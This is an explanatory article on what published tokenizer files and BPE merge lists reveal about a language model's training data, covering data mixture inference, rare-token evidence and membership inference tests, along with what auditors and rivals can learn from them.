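# Publishing tokenizers and merge lists: what outsiders can audit and what attackers can learn

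## What a tokenizer contains and who publishes one

A tokenizer is the software that turns text into the numbers a language model works on, and the model's output back into text. Before training the model, developers generate the tokenizer's contents by running a counting procedure over a large sample of text, and the resulting data files carry traces of that sample. Many developers publish all of these files, while others publish some or none.

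Publishing a tokenizer's files lets outsiders check a model, but it also lets them infer what the model was trained on. A customer can use the files to work out in advance what a request will cost, and an auditor can look for languages that the developer neglected. Competitors and attackers can read the same files. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used them to estimate how much of a developer's text was English, how much was code and how much came from books. The makers of the strongest models treat these proportions as a trade secret. Auditors and competitors draw the same inference from the files, so a developer can't publish them for auditors without also giving them to competitors.

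### Why models need tokens

A language model does arithmetic, so text has to be converted to numbers first. Those numbers stand for tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Tokens are a compromise between numbering letters and numbering whole words. Numbering letters would turn every text into a very long sequence, which takes a lot of computation to process. A list of whole words would keep sequences short, but it would be enormous and still lack new names and most misspellings.

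The average token is about four bytes of text, according to *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the notes to OpenAI's tokenizer library. Jain gives the example of "encoding", which often splits into "encod" and "ing". Because "ing" appears in many other words, a model is trained on it in many contexts and can learn how it is used. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token in English, though the ratio can be quite different in other languages. A tokenizer may also assign different numbers to "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front, because they are different strings.

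That number is the token ID. The model uses it to look up one row in a table of learned values, and the rest of the computation starts from that row. An ID therefore means nothing without the list that matches it to a piece of text, and a model works properly only with the list its developer used in training.

### How byte-pair encoding builds the list

Nearly all modern language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. The procedure first splits the training text into words and the words into their smallest units. It then counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and records that pair. It keeps counting and joining pairs until the vocabulary, the set of all tokens so far, reaches the size the developer chose.

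Suppose the training text has eleven words, with "cat" appearing five times, "hat" four times and "cats" twice. The starting vocabulary is the five letters a, c, h, s and t.

| Step | Neighbouring pairs and their counts | Pair joined | The words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a+t 11, c+a 7, h+a 4, t+s 2 | a+t gives "at" | c·at, h·at, c·at·s |
| 2 | c+at 7, h+at 4, at+s 2 | c+at gives "cat" | cat, h·at, cat·s |
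| 3 | h+at 4, cat+s 2 | h+at gives "hat" | cat, hat, cat·s |
| 4 | cat+s 2 | cat+s gives "cats" | cat, hat, cats |

Pairs must be recounted after each merge because merging changes the counts. The pair at+s occurs twice at step 2 but not at all at step 3, since step 2 merged every "at" with the "s" that followed it. After four merges the vocabulary has nine tokens, the five letters and the four new pieces. The third column, read from top to bottom, is the merge list.

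To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order training produced them. For example, "chats", which was not in the corpus, starts as "c", "h", "a", "t", "s". The first merge joins "a" and "t". The second joins "c" to an "at" directly after it, so it doesn't apply here because "h" is between them. The third joins "h" and "at". The fourth requires "cat", so it doesn't apply either. The resulting tokens are "c", "hat" and "s".

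If "hat" occurs eight times in the corpus instead of four, the first merge is still a+t. But h+at then occurs eight times and c+at seven, so "hat" enters the vocabulary before "cat". Training ends with the same nine tokens in a different order. The change in word frequency is therefore visible in the order of the tokens but not in the unordered set.

Real tokenizers differ from the toy mainly in scale and in their starting units. Most begin with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can spell out any string in any script. The SentencePiece library, which Google used for its Gemma models, begins with characters. The developer sets the share of characters in the training text that must get their own tokens, usually about 99.95%, and the tokenizer uses bytes for the rest.

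### What the files hold

A complete release has five parts, though developers package them differently and some combine two parts in one file.

The vocabulary lists every token with its ID. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) reports 151,645 entries in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen-2, and Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports 256,000 in Gemma 2's.

The merge list records the joined pairs in order. Sawada and Goyal point out that it contains strictly more information than the vocabulary, since it fixes both the order of the merges and the two parts that formed each token. It also determines how a word splits when the vocabulary allows several ways. In their example, applying the merges in order can split "quantize" into "qu", "an", "tize". A program that has only the vocabulary might instead take the longest matching token at each step, which gives "quanti", "z", "e", or use the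 fewest tokens, which gives "quant", "ize". The vocabulary allows all three splits, but the model was trained only on the first kind.

A tokenizer applies splitting rules before any merging starts, a step called pretokenization. Merges cannot cross these splits, so a rule that cuts text at spaces prevents "it is" from becoming a single token, however often the phrase occurs. Google's rules for Gemma also break every number into single digits and preserve runs of spaces.

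Special tokens are markers that the developer adds by hand to show, for example, where a document ends, where a user's turn starts or where an image goes. A public copy of the *tokenizer_config* file for Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, has entries for images, audio, the end of a turn and calls to outside tools. A tokenizer has to keep these markers apart from identical ordinary text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “tokenization”*, gives an example from Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. The marker that opens the assistant's turn has the single ID 32001, but the same characters, treated as plain text, become six ordinary tokens. If software confuses the two, a user can type a marker that only the application should be able to insert.

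The chat template, finally, is the recipe that arranges a conversation into one long string, with the right markers between the messages.

Only the vocabulary and the merge list depend on counts from the tokenizer's training text. The other parts record design decisions, which may reveal a product feature, such as support for audio, but reveal almost nothing about which texts the developer collected.

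### Why a numbered vocabulary gives away the merges

A developer worried about the merge list might publish only the vocabulary. This usually hides very little, because software normally assigns token IDs in the order training created the tokens. In the toy example, the letters would have IDs 0 to 4, followed by "at" as 5, "cat" as 6, "hat" as 7 and "cats" as 8.

Someone who has only that numbered list can recover the merges by working up from the lowest new number. Token 5 is "at", which can only be made from "a" and "t", so that was the first merge. Applying this merge to the letters of token 6 leaves "c" and "at", which must be the second pair. For token 8, the three merges already recovered reduce "cats" to "cat" and "s". At every step the new token splits into exactly two parts, the pair that training joined. Hayase and colleagues note that this method recovers the complete merge list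 from any vocabulary that lists tokens in the order they were created.

Sorting the toy vocabulary alphabetically and removing the numbers destroys part of this information. A reader can still tell that "at" came before "cat" and "hat", since neither could have formed without it, and that "cat" came before "cats". But the reader can no longer tell whether "cat" came before "hat", and so can't tell which word the corpus contained more often.

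OpenAI's library has no separate merge list. Jain's notes describe an encoding as a splitting pattern, a set of special tokens and a table of "mergeable ranks", in which each token has one number that serves as both its ID and its place in the merging order. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, uses a different format, but its software for converting SentencePiece files also depends on token IDs. It finds every pair of tokens that could form a third and sorts the results by ID. Hayase and colleagues noticed that this produces redundant merges. The converted list for Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, has three merges that produce "the" with a space in front, and only one of them can ever take effect. They had to remove such duplicates before analysing the list.

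The numbering is a convention, and real files sometimes depart from it. The first 1,395 merges in the Gemma file join line breaks, tabs and spaces into longer runs, and do not follow the order of the IDs. Hayase and colleagues concluded that someone had added them by hand. After they removed these merges, the rest matched the order of the vocabulary. The numbering can also show whose tokenizer a developer started from. In Llama 3, the first 100,000 merges are OpenAI's, copied from the GPT-3.5 tokenizer, followed by 27,744 of Meta's own.

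### Who publishes what in late 2026

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have little choice but to publish the tokenizer too, because the parameters are useless without the matching token IDs. The software library Keras, for example, loads Gemma 4's tokenizer from a published file named tokenizer.json (Keras' *gemma4 tokenizer*).

The main Chinese developers mostly fall under this heading, though the direct evidence is for older models. *tiktoken 3.5.0*, a third-party library unrelated to OpenAI's library of the same name, includes the tokenizers of DeepSeek's V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 alongside those of Meta and Mistral. Sawada and Goyal deleted as many as 149,802 merges from the Qwen-2 tokenizer to test the effect on the model, which they could do only because the merge list was public. Newer open-weight releases from the same companies need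 a public tokenizer for the same technical reason, but that reason does not apply to models that Chinese companies offer only as an online service.

Closed models, which customers reach only through the developer's servers, vary much more.

OpenAI has published its encodings for years. Its table of model names, *tiktoken / model.py*, assigns one encoding to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a later one to GPT-4o and the o1 and o3 models. The cloud company Modal reported in *What is o200k Harmony?* (2025) that another followed in August 2025 with GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss. Willison wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had not confirmed whether GPT-6 uses the same tokenizer as the GPT-5 family, and that users had complained about it. Willison also pointed to an experiment by William Liu, who sent 31 test texts to seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. The token counts were identical across all seven models for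 every text, with a total of 44,794 tokens per model. Two different vocabularies would be unlikely to match on all 31 texts, so GPT-6 very probably uses the old tokenizer, but this is an inference from token counts that OpenAI could easily confirm or correct.

Anthropic published a tokenizer for its early Claude models as a small package for counting tokens. It now warns that the package's counts have not been accurate since Claude 3 and are only "a very rough approximation". Customers instead have an online counter, which returns only a total. In the example in Anthropic's *Token counting*, the counter returns 14 for a short greeting with a one-line instruction, with no indication of where one token ends and the next begins. According to the same documentation, the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2 share the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, which produces roughly 30%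 more tokens from the same text than earlier models' tokenizers did. Outsiders have tried to provide substitutes, including *ctok*, an unofficial program that reconstructs Claude's token counts offline.

Google keeps the Gemini models closed but shows more of their tokenizer than Anthropic does of Claude's. Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* describes a service that lets a customer submit a sentence and get back every token with its ID. A German edition, *Tokens auflisten und zählen*, uses Gemini 3.8 Flash as its example. Two of the printed samples split the same question into the same eleven pieces but give " the" different IDs, 573 and 506, so at least one sample was probably left over from an older tokenizer.

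Google's software kit can also do this work on the customer's own machine. Google's *Class LocalTokenizer* labels the feature experimental, restricts it to text, and makes support for future Gemini versions depend on open-source tokenizer models. *Gemma* (2024) says the first Gemma used "a subset" of the Gemini tokenizer, and *Gemma 2* says Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemini share the same one. An unofficial port, *gemini-tokenizer 0.2.0*, now applies the Gemma 3 tokenizer, with its 262,144 tokens, to all Gemini models up to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. If that is right, Google in effect published the tokenizer of its closed Gemini models when it released Gemma 3.

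Much less is on record about xAI. Willison noted in March 2024 that a browser tool for trying out tokenizers included the one for Grok-1, an early xAI model. This shows that the Grok-1 tokenizer was public in 2024, but not whether xAI publishes the tokenizers for its current Grok models.

### The usual reason for publishing

Companies with closed models publish tokenizers mostly so that customers can estimate what a request will cost, as Hayase and colleagues observe. Providers charge by the token, and the number of tokens is hard to guess from a text's length. Willison ran one long prompt through Anthropic's counter and got 5,039 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7, which made the same text 46% more expensive because the price per token hadn't changed. For a 30-page document the increase was only 8%, so an average of the two would have been a poor estimate for either text.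 OpenAI lists other uses for a token count, such as checking that a prompt fits within the model's limit or sending short requests to a faster model.

Estimating cost is a weaker reason for releasing tokenizer files than it looks, because an online token counter is the better tool for most customers who want a price. OpenAI cautions that a local count leaves out images and files, and can miss the tokens that mark the boundaries between messages or describe tools. Its online counter includes all of them. Anthropic's counter is free and covers most kinds of input, within a limit of 5,000 to 20,000 requests a minute. A local tokenizer does work offline, and it lets a company measure a confidential document without sending it to anyone. But a developer can provide an online counter without revealing any of the vocabulary, while an auditor who wants to know what went into the training data needs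 the tokens themselves and, above all, their order.

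## How the order of merges reveals the mix of training data

BPE always joins the most frequent pair, and pair frequencies differ between languages and between prose and program code. The order of the merge list therefore depends on how much of each the developer used to train the tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues used this dependence to estimate the proportions, a task they named data mixture inference. The investigator picks a set of categories, such as English, French and code, and the method estimates each one's share of the training text.

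Some signs of the training mix are visible in a merge list without any calculation, though they don't give percentages. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in program code and rare in prose. In most of the commercial lists that allow runs of spaces, the first merge joins two spaces, because programmers indent with them. The first merge in GPT-2's list, from 2019, joins a space and a "t", as one would expect from English text.

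Tokenizers are easier to study in this way than the models that use them. *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (Hayase, 2026) gives three reasons: the investigator knows exactly which algorithm the developer ran, the algorithm normally gives the same result every time, and anyone can train comparison tokenizers on ordinary processors. Training a language model is expensive and partly random, and developers often keep the details secret.

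### Each merge as an inequality

The investigator needs the merge list, a sample of text for each category, and a reasonable guess at the rules that split text before merging. The samples should resemble the developer's text but don't have to come from it.

A program applies the published merges to each sample, one at a time and in order. Before each merge it counts how often every neighbouring pair occurs per megabyte. Write aᵢ for the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ(p, t) for the count of pair p in that category just before step t. The frequency of p in the developer's mix is then the sum of the category counts, each weighted by its share. If training merged pair m at step t, no other pair can have been more frequent at that point:

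Σ aᵢ·cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σ aᵢ·cᵢ(p, t), for every other pair p

The program has measured all the counts, so the shares are the only unknowns. Each inequality rules out some mixes, and the true mix should be among those that remain.

This example uses a tokenizer trained only on English and Python code, with invented counts for three pairs. Python makes up a share p of the training data, and English makes up the rest.

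| Pair | Per MB of English | Per MB of Python | Per MB of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| space + space | 2 | 40 | 2 + 38p |
| t + h | 30 | 6 | 30 − 24p |
| ) + : | 0 | 20 | 20p |

If the first merge in the list joins the two spaces, that pair must have been at least as frequent as "th", so 2 + 38p ≥ 30 − 24p, which gives p ≥ 28/62, or about 45%. Comparing the two spaces with the bracket and colon doesn't narrow the range of p further, because 2 + 38p is larger than 20p for any mix.

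The next entry is "th". Joining the spaces did not change the other two counts, so "th" must have been at least as frequent as the bracket-colon pair. That means 30 − 24p ≥ 20p, so p is at most 30/44, or about 68%. Together, the two merges put Python's share between 45% and 68%.

Comparing more pairs narrows the range of possible mixes further. Suppose "er" occurs 22 times per megabyte in English and 14 times in Python, and comes after "th" in the merge list. Then 30 − 24p ≥ 22 − 8p, so Python's share can't be above 50%. A real merge list has tens of thousands of entries, and each was at least as frequent as every other pair available when it was merged.

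### Allowing for imperfect samples

In practice the inequalities usually contradict one another, because the investigator's samples differ from the developer's text. Suppose the English sample in the example is slightly unusual and contains "er" 24 times per megabyte instead of 22. The comparison between "th" and "er" now requires a Python share of at most about 43%, but the merge of the two spaces still requires at least 45%, so no mix satisfies both.

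Hayase and colleagues therefore let each inequality bend, at a price. They add two correction terms, known as slack variables, neither of which may be negative:

v(t) + w(p) + Σ aᵢ·cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σ aᵢ·cᵢ(p, t)

The term v(t) belongs to the merge at step t and grows when that pair was more common in the developer's text than in the samples. The term w(p) belongs to a competing pair and grows when the samples contain too much of it. Any mix would satisfy every inequality if the corrections were large enough, so the method looks for the shares that minimize the sum of all the v(t) and w(p). The shares must also be non-negative and sum to one. In the example, the smallest total is a correction of about 0.3 occurrences per megabyte to the count of "er", which puts Python's share at 45%.

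This problem is a linear program because it minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems exactly, but the number of inequalities makes this one difficult. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 30,000 merge steps and up to 900 million possible pairs at each step, which gives up to about 27 trillion inequalities. Hayase and colleagues used at most the first 30,000 merges of any list, and even a modest number of merges can produce tens of billions of inequalities.

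Nearly all of these inequalities are irrelevant, since a pair that hardly ever occurs won't outnumber the pair that was merged. The solver therefore starts with none. It guesses equal shares for all categories, finds the inequalities that this guess violates, and solves a small linear program that contains only those. The solution is a better guess but may violate other inequalities, so the solver adds those and solves again until the solution satisfies the full program. That solution is also optimal for the full program, because both programs minimise the same sum and the full one only has more restrictions.

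The program can check a guess at the data mix quickly because each merge changes the counts of only a few hundred pairs. It stores those changes and keeps the pairs sorted by frequency, which lets it check 30,000 merges in under ten seconds. Solving took a few minutes for easy cases and up to a day for commercial tokenizers, all without graphics processors, so a university group or any competitor has enough computing power to do it.

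### Tests on known mixtures

To measure the method's accuracy, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on mixtures they chose. Some settings mixed 5 to 112 natural languages, others mixed 5 to 30 programming languages, and another mixed web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code. For each setting, they trained 100 tokenizers, each on 10 GB of text with randomly drawn shares, and then estimated those shares using separate samples of up to 1 GB per category.

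They compared the method with random guessing and two simpler approaches. One measures how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category, because a tokenizer should need fewer tokens for text like its training data. The other assigns each token to the category where it is most common and counts the tokens in each category. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a drop of 1 means the squared error is ten times smaller. The last column converts the method's result into a typical error in percentage points.

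| Setting | Random guess | Compactness | Counting tokens | Merge order | Typical error of merge order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 languages | −1.39 | −2.02 | −2.12 | −7.30 | 0.02 |
| 112 languages | −3.82 | −4.15 | −4.46 | −7.69 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | −1.39 | −2.54 | −1.92 | −6.46 | 0.06 |
| 5 sources | −1.39 | −1.69 | −1.64 | −3.74 | 1.3 |

The method works best on natural languages because their vocabularies barely overlap. Programming languages share brackets, indents and English variable names. Books and Wikipedia articles in English use largely the same words at slightly different rates, so the method has far fewer differences to detect, but its error is still only 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guessing.

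The token-counting column also shows how much the merge order helps, since token counting ignores it. With five languages, the typical error is almost 9 percentage points for token counting, compared with 0.02 when the merge order is used. Sawada and Goyal remark that a vocabulary without the order is harder to use for attacks, and for this attack the difference is very large.

### What the method found in tokenizers up to 2024

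Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to ten published tokenizers, using 116 categories: 111 languages, code, and four kinds of English text. The table groups their estimates for eight of the tokenizers, in percent. The English total includes books.

| Tokenizer | Year | English | of which books | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 99 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 34 | 7 | 63 | 3 |
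| Llama | 2023 | 49 | 23 | 19 | 32 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 2023 | 39 | 17 | 57 | 4 |
| Gemma | 2024 | 46 | 13 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 2024 | 21 | 9 | 30 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 28 | 7 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2024 | 35 | 10 | 18 | 47 |

The estimates mostly agree with what developers had said about their data. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's data for English. Mistral had named five languages for its earlier models, and the same five rank highest in the estimate for its earlier tokenizer. Meta had said that part of Llama's data covered twenty languages in the Latin or Cyrillic script, and the estimate gives Chinese, Arabic and Hindi 0.0% each. The developers of GPT-NeoX, an open model, trained its tokenizer on a public collection called the Pile, and the estimate is broadly consistent with that collection's contents.

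In 2024, Hayase and colleagues estimated that the non-English share of the training data for OpenAI's tokenizers rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o. They also found that Meta had added merges to OpenAI's list mainly to cover more languages. They estimated that the training data for Claude's tokenizer was 57% code and included hardly any non-English text, and they think this is probably why Anthropic trained a new tokenizer for Claude 3. Anthropic has not published that tokenizer or its successors, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for current Claude models.

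The old estimate of 39% probably still describes the tokenizer of a current OpenAI model. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and gpt-oss have the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, and the identical token counts that William Liu found suggest that GPT-6 does too. The estimate is weak evidence of what OpenAI trained that model on, because the company chose the tokenizer's training text in 2024 or earlier.

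### Later tokenizers and later methods

No comparable set of estimates seems to have appeared for the tokenizers of 2025 and 2026, although many of the files are public. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) ran speed tests on the tokenizers of Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 and Gemma 3, among others. It classes Gemma 3's merge rules as "improper", roughly meaning that BPE training would not produce them in that order, and it could not repair them as it had repaired those of Llama 3.1. The fault may come from converting the file between formats, like the redundant merges in Llama 3's list. Until someone checks, it would be unsafe to rely on an estimate from Gemma 3's list, which is the one a rival of Google would most want to analyse because Gemini probably uses it too.

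Newer work examines single tokens rather than whole categories. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in natural language is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Token IDs follow the order of merging, so a token's ID roughly indicates how often it occurred. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained tokenizers on open datasets, fitted a line relating ID to frequency, and used it to look for Chinese spam in GPT-4o's data. Almost half of the longer Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 773 of them, came from pornography, gambling and similar material, compared with 1% in Qwen's. They used the ID of one such token, the name of an adult film actress, to estimate that related pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. OpenAI has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can verify the figure.

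A year later, the same lead author improved on this method in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted up to 14 lines instead of one, because tokens with similar IDs can differ a lot in frequency. For each token, they averaged the lines' predictions, giving more weight to lines with many known tokens nearby. They then added up the predicted token frequencies to estimate the share of each language and source.

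They also tested the merge-order method on SmolLM, a rare model whose developers released both the tokenizer and the training text. The merge-order estimate had a mean relative error of 9.1% across SmolLM's three data sources, compared with about 6% for the new method. For single tokens on the same tokenizer, the one-line method of 2025 was off by 14% to 20% and the new one by under 6%. The 0.5% figure is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than as a measurement. Several of the 2026 authors work for Alibaba's Qwen team, but the paper includes no test on Qwen because, they write, its training data is unpublished.

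### How far to trust the percentages

The error of 0.02 percentage points in the language tests depends on having samples from the same source as the developer's text, which no outsider has. Hayase and colleagues tested the method without such samples by training tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but taking the pair counts from Wikipedia. The typical error rose from about 0.015 percentage points to 1.7 (a log error of −7.66 versus −3.53). The estimates were about a hundred times less precise but still informative, since random guessing would miss by about 12 points. Using more Wikipedia text improved the results up to a point, then made them worse.

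Zhang and colleagues saw the same weakness in their 2026 tests. They used equal mixtures of four languages and of four sources, and took their samples from different datasets than those used to train the tokenizers. The merge-order method overestimated the shares of English and French and underestimated those of Chinese and Japanese, with a mean relative error of 9%. The error for sources was 15%, mainly because the method overestimated the share of web text.

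Tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes cause further errors. The counts for a script with thousands of characters are spread over many pairs, so its merges come late in the list and the method undercounts it. In tests with ten languages, the log error (lower is better) was −4.09 for character-based tokenizers and −7.65 for byte-based ones. Llama, Gemma and the first Mistral tokenizer start from characters.

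The investigator may also leave out a category that the developer used. Hayase and colleagues tested this by omitting between 1 and 50 of the 112 languages from the solver's input. The estimates for the remaining languages got worse as the omitted share grew, but they were still much more accurate than guessing.

The method assumes that each merge was the most frequent pair when it was added, which is not true of every entry in a hand-edited list. The estimate for Llama 3 therefore covers only the merges that Meta added to OpenAI's list.

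All this makes the large numbers in the table credible and the small ones doubtful. The 36-point difference leaves no reasonable doubt that GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on far more non-English text than GPT-3.5's. The claim that 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of GPT-4o's text is much weaker. The full results list GPT-4o's text as 0.2% Lojban, an invented language for which the investigators had only 1.5 MB of sample text, and 0.0% Hungarian. They also list 0.0% Hungarian for Llama, although Meta included it among Llama's twenty languages. An auditor looking for neglected languages would be relying on these small numbers.

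### The tokenizer's text is not the model's text

Even a perfect estimate of the mix would describe only the text that trained the tokenizer. Developers train a tokenizer once, on a sample, and then train the model on a far larger collection. The two mixes should ideally match, since a tokenizer encodes unfamiliar text poorly, but they can differ.

Llama is the clearest case of a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's, because Meta published the model's mix. Books made up 4.5% of the model's data but an estimated 23.1% of the tokenizer's. The share of web text was 82% for the model and an estimated 11.3% for the tokenizer, and the share of code was 4.5% and an estimated 19.2%. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix with many more books, perhaps because books have a more standard vocabulary than web pages.

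There is some evidence against this. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the training data of Llama's tokenizer as Llama's pretraining data. The method is also weakest on English sources and character-based tokenizers, and both apply here. But it is much better at telling languages apart, and the share of each language doesn't match the model's data either. Nearly a third of the tokenizer's estimated text is in languages other than English, whereas Meta's twenty languages were in the Wikipedia part of the model's data, which was 4.5% of the total. Both accounts can be true if Meta used the same documents for the tokenizer and the model but in different proportions.

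A method that doesn't use the tokenizer supports this reading. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) had models write freely in response to neutral prompts, used a classifier to sort the output into types of source, and corrected the totals for how often the classifier confused one type with another. For the smallest Llama model, the result overlapped 95% with the mix that Meta reported. By the same measure, the tokenizer estimate overlaps by only 27%, or by 59% if all the foreign-language text counts as web pages. Text generated by Llama is therefore a better guide to its training mix than its tokenizer is.

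Free writing has limits too. The overlap fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 types of source, and to 30% with 87 programming languages. Luo and colleagues also warn that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can distort what it writes. Most closed models are available only as assistants. For those models, an old merge list may be the better evidence, particularly about languages.

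Even when a tokenizer and a model are trained on the same text, the mix of languages each one sees can differ. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that used the same collections for both. The program that packs documents into training sequences discarded 30% to 44% of the text, and how much it discarded from each language depended on the tokenizer. With one tokenizer, Chinese's share of the data was 38% larger than the researchers had set. With a tokenizer trained only on English, Tamil's share was 41% smaller. At those rates, a language meant to make up 10% of the data could make up from about 6% to 14%.

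### What a rival or an attacker gains

Hayase and colleagues note that finding a good data mix takes many experiments that few organisations can afford. A rival would therefore save money by copying one, but it would need the mix used to train the model, and the merge list reveals the mix used to train the tokenizer. Anyone who had copied the shares estimated for Llama would have used five times Meta's share of books and about a seventh of its share of web text. The estimate also doesn't show how the developer filtered the text.

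A competitor learns more about a developer's plans, because developers often design a tokenizer with future models in mind, and a new one can be an early sign of their priorities. The jump to 39% non-English text in the tokenizer's training data showed that OpenAI was investing in other languages. But OpenAI was announcing that anyway and released the tokenizer together with the model, so competitors got some extra detail without any advance notice.

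Hayase and colleagues suggest that an attacker trying to find out whether particular documents were in the training data (membership inference) could use the shares to start with the largest categories, but they did not test whether this helps. Luo and colleagues warn that the mix could also expose a model's weak spots by showing which subjects were rare in its training data. An auditor could use the same information to find these weak spots and have them fixed. An attacker can also find a weak language more directly, by trying a few prompts in it.

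The estimated shares are arguably more useful to auditors and researchers than to attackers. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) predicts that methods like this will help outsiders judge the language coverage and possible biases of closed models. Hayase writes that for many tokenizers, the estimates are the only public information about the training data. They can show that a developer gave a major language almost no weight, or that books probably made up a substantial part of the text.

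The order of the merges can't show an author which books a developer used. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) instead use the vocabulary's rare tokens as evidence of whether a developer used a particular collection.

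## How the vocabulary reveals whether a dataset was used

### A username with its own token

OpenAI's tokenizers for GPT-2 and GPT-4 both have a token for " davidjl", with a leading space. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, thinks it probably comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in r/counting, a forum where people take turns posting the next whole number. The token lacks the digits because OpenAI's splitting rules separate letters from numbers before merging starts.

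The blog post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traces this token and the usernames of several other members to a chart of the forum's most active posters. It traces other odd entries in the GPT-2 vocabulary to equally narrow sources, such as the game Kerbal Space Program (ten entries) and the page code of an online shop (several entries).

BPE gives a string its own token only if the string is frequent enough to be merged before the vocabulary is full. Suppose the cut-off is 1,000 occurrences and an investigator wants to know whether a developer used text from a certain forum. The counts in this table are invented.

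| String | Uses in the forum | Uses in the rest of the training text | Token without the forum? | Token with the forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " people" | 2,000 | 5,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A busy member's username | 900 | 300 | No | Yes |
| A quiet member's username | 20 | 5 | No | No |

If the vocabulary contains the username of a forum member who posts often, the forum was probably in the training text. Common words like "people" and the usernames of members who rarely post don't help, because the former get tokens whether or not the developer used the forum and the latter never do.

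Even so, a token shows only that a string was frequent, not which site it came from. OpenAI's text may have contained the forum's posts, the chart, or copies of either from other sites. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method can estimate from a token's ID how frequent the string was, but it can't identify the source. In their earlier work on Chinese spam, they found one of GPT-4o's gambling tokens 67 times on a single news site, at the top and bottom of mostly ordinary text. Such phrases appear on many sites, so the token is poor evidence that OpenAI used text from that one.

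### Tokenizers trained with and without the dataset

A proper test has to establish which strings would have become tokens even without the dataset. Meng Tong, Yuntao Du and colleagues do this in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They train comparison tokenizers, called shadow tokenizers, on known text, some with the dataset in question and some without it. They then check which group the published tokenizer resembles more.

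Most earlier membership tests examine the model's output instead, and researchers have struggled to measure how well those tests work. Measuring a test's errors requires a model whose training data is known, and training a large one is too expensive. Researchers therefore use models that other people trained, which are often much smaller than commercial ones, and they may be wrong about which texts those models saw. The texts inside and outside the training data may also differ in date, so a test can appear to work when it only distinguishes old text from new. Tokenizers avoid most of these problems because researchers can cheaply train their own on known data. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, training one took about a minute and a half.

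The experiments used 1,681,296 web pages from 4,133 websites in C4, a public collection of cleaned English web text. Each website counted as one dataset and averaged about 400 pages. A random half of the sites became the training text for the target tokenizers, whose vocabularies ranged from 80,000 to 200,000 tokens. The largest is the same size as the vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, and the targets compressed text about as well as commercial tokenizers do. The task for each test was to classify all 4,133 sites as members, which were in the training text, or non-members.

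They report results mainly as AUC, the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. To check that the two halves didn't differ in some obvious way, they trained a classifier on only the words on each site, with no information about the tokenizer. It scored 0.513, barely better than guessing.

### Why comparing merge order fails

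The most obvious test compares merge lists. If the target's merge order correlates better with those of shadow tokenizers trained on the site's data than with those of shadow tokenizers trained without it, the site was probably in the target's training data. Tong and colleagues tried this with a standard rank correlation and got an AUC between 0.493 and 0.495 for every vocabulary size, which is no better than guessing.

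Merge order works well for estimating the mix of languages because a language can be a large share of the training text and affect thousands of merges. One website among about 2,070 is roughly 0.05% of the text. Adding it barely changes the merge order, and the correlation averages over all merges, so the few tokens that do change have almost no effect on it.

Compression fails too. A test of how compactly the target encodes the site reached an AUC of only 0.51.

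### Two tests that work

Tong and colleagues' Vocabulary Overlap test ignores the order and uses only what they call distinctive tokens, which appear only in tokenizers trained with the site or only in tokenizers trained without it. To find them, the investigator trains the shadow tokenizers, 96 of them in the main experiments, and removes the common words by discarding every token that appears in at least one tokenizer of each kind.

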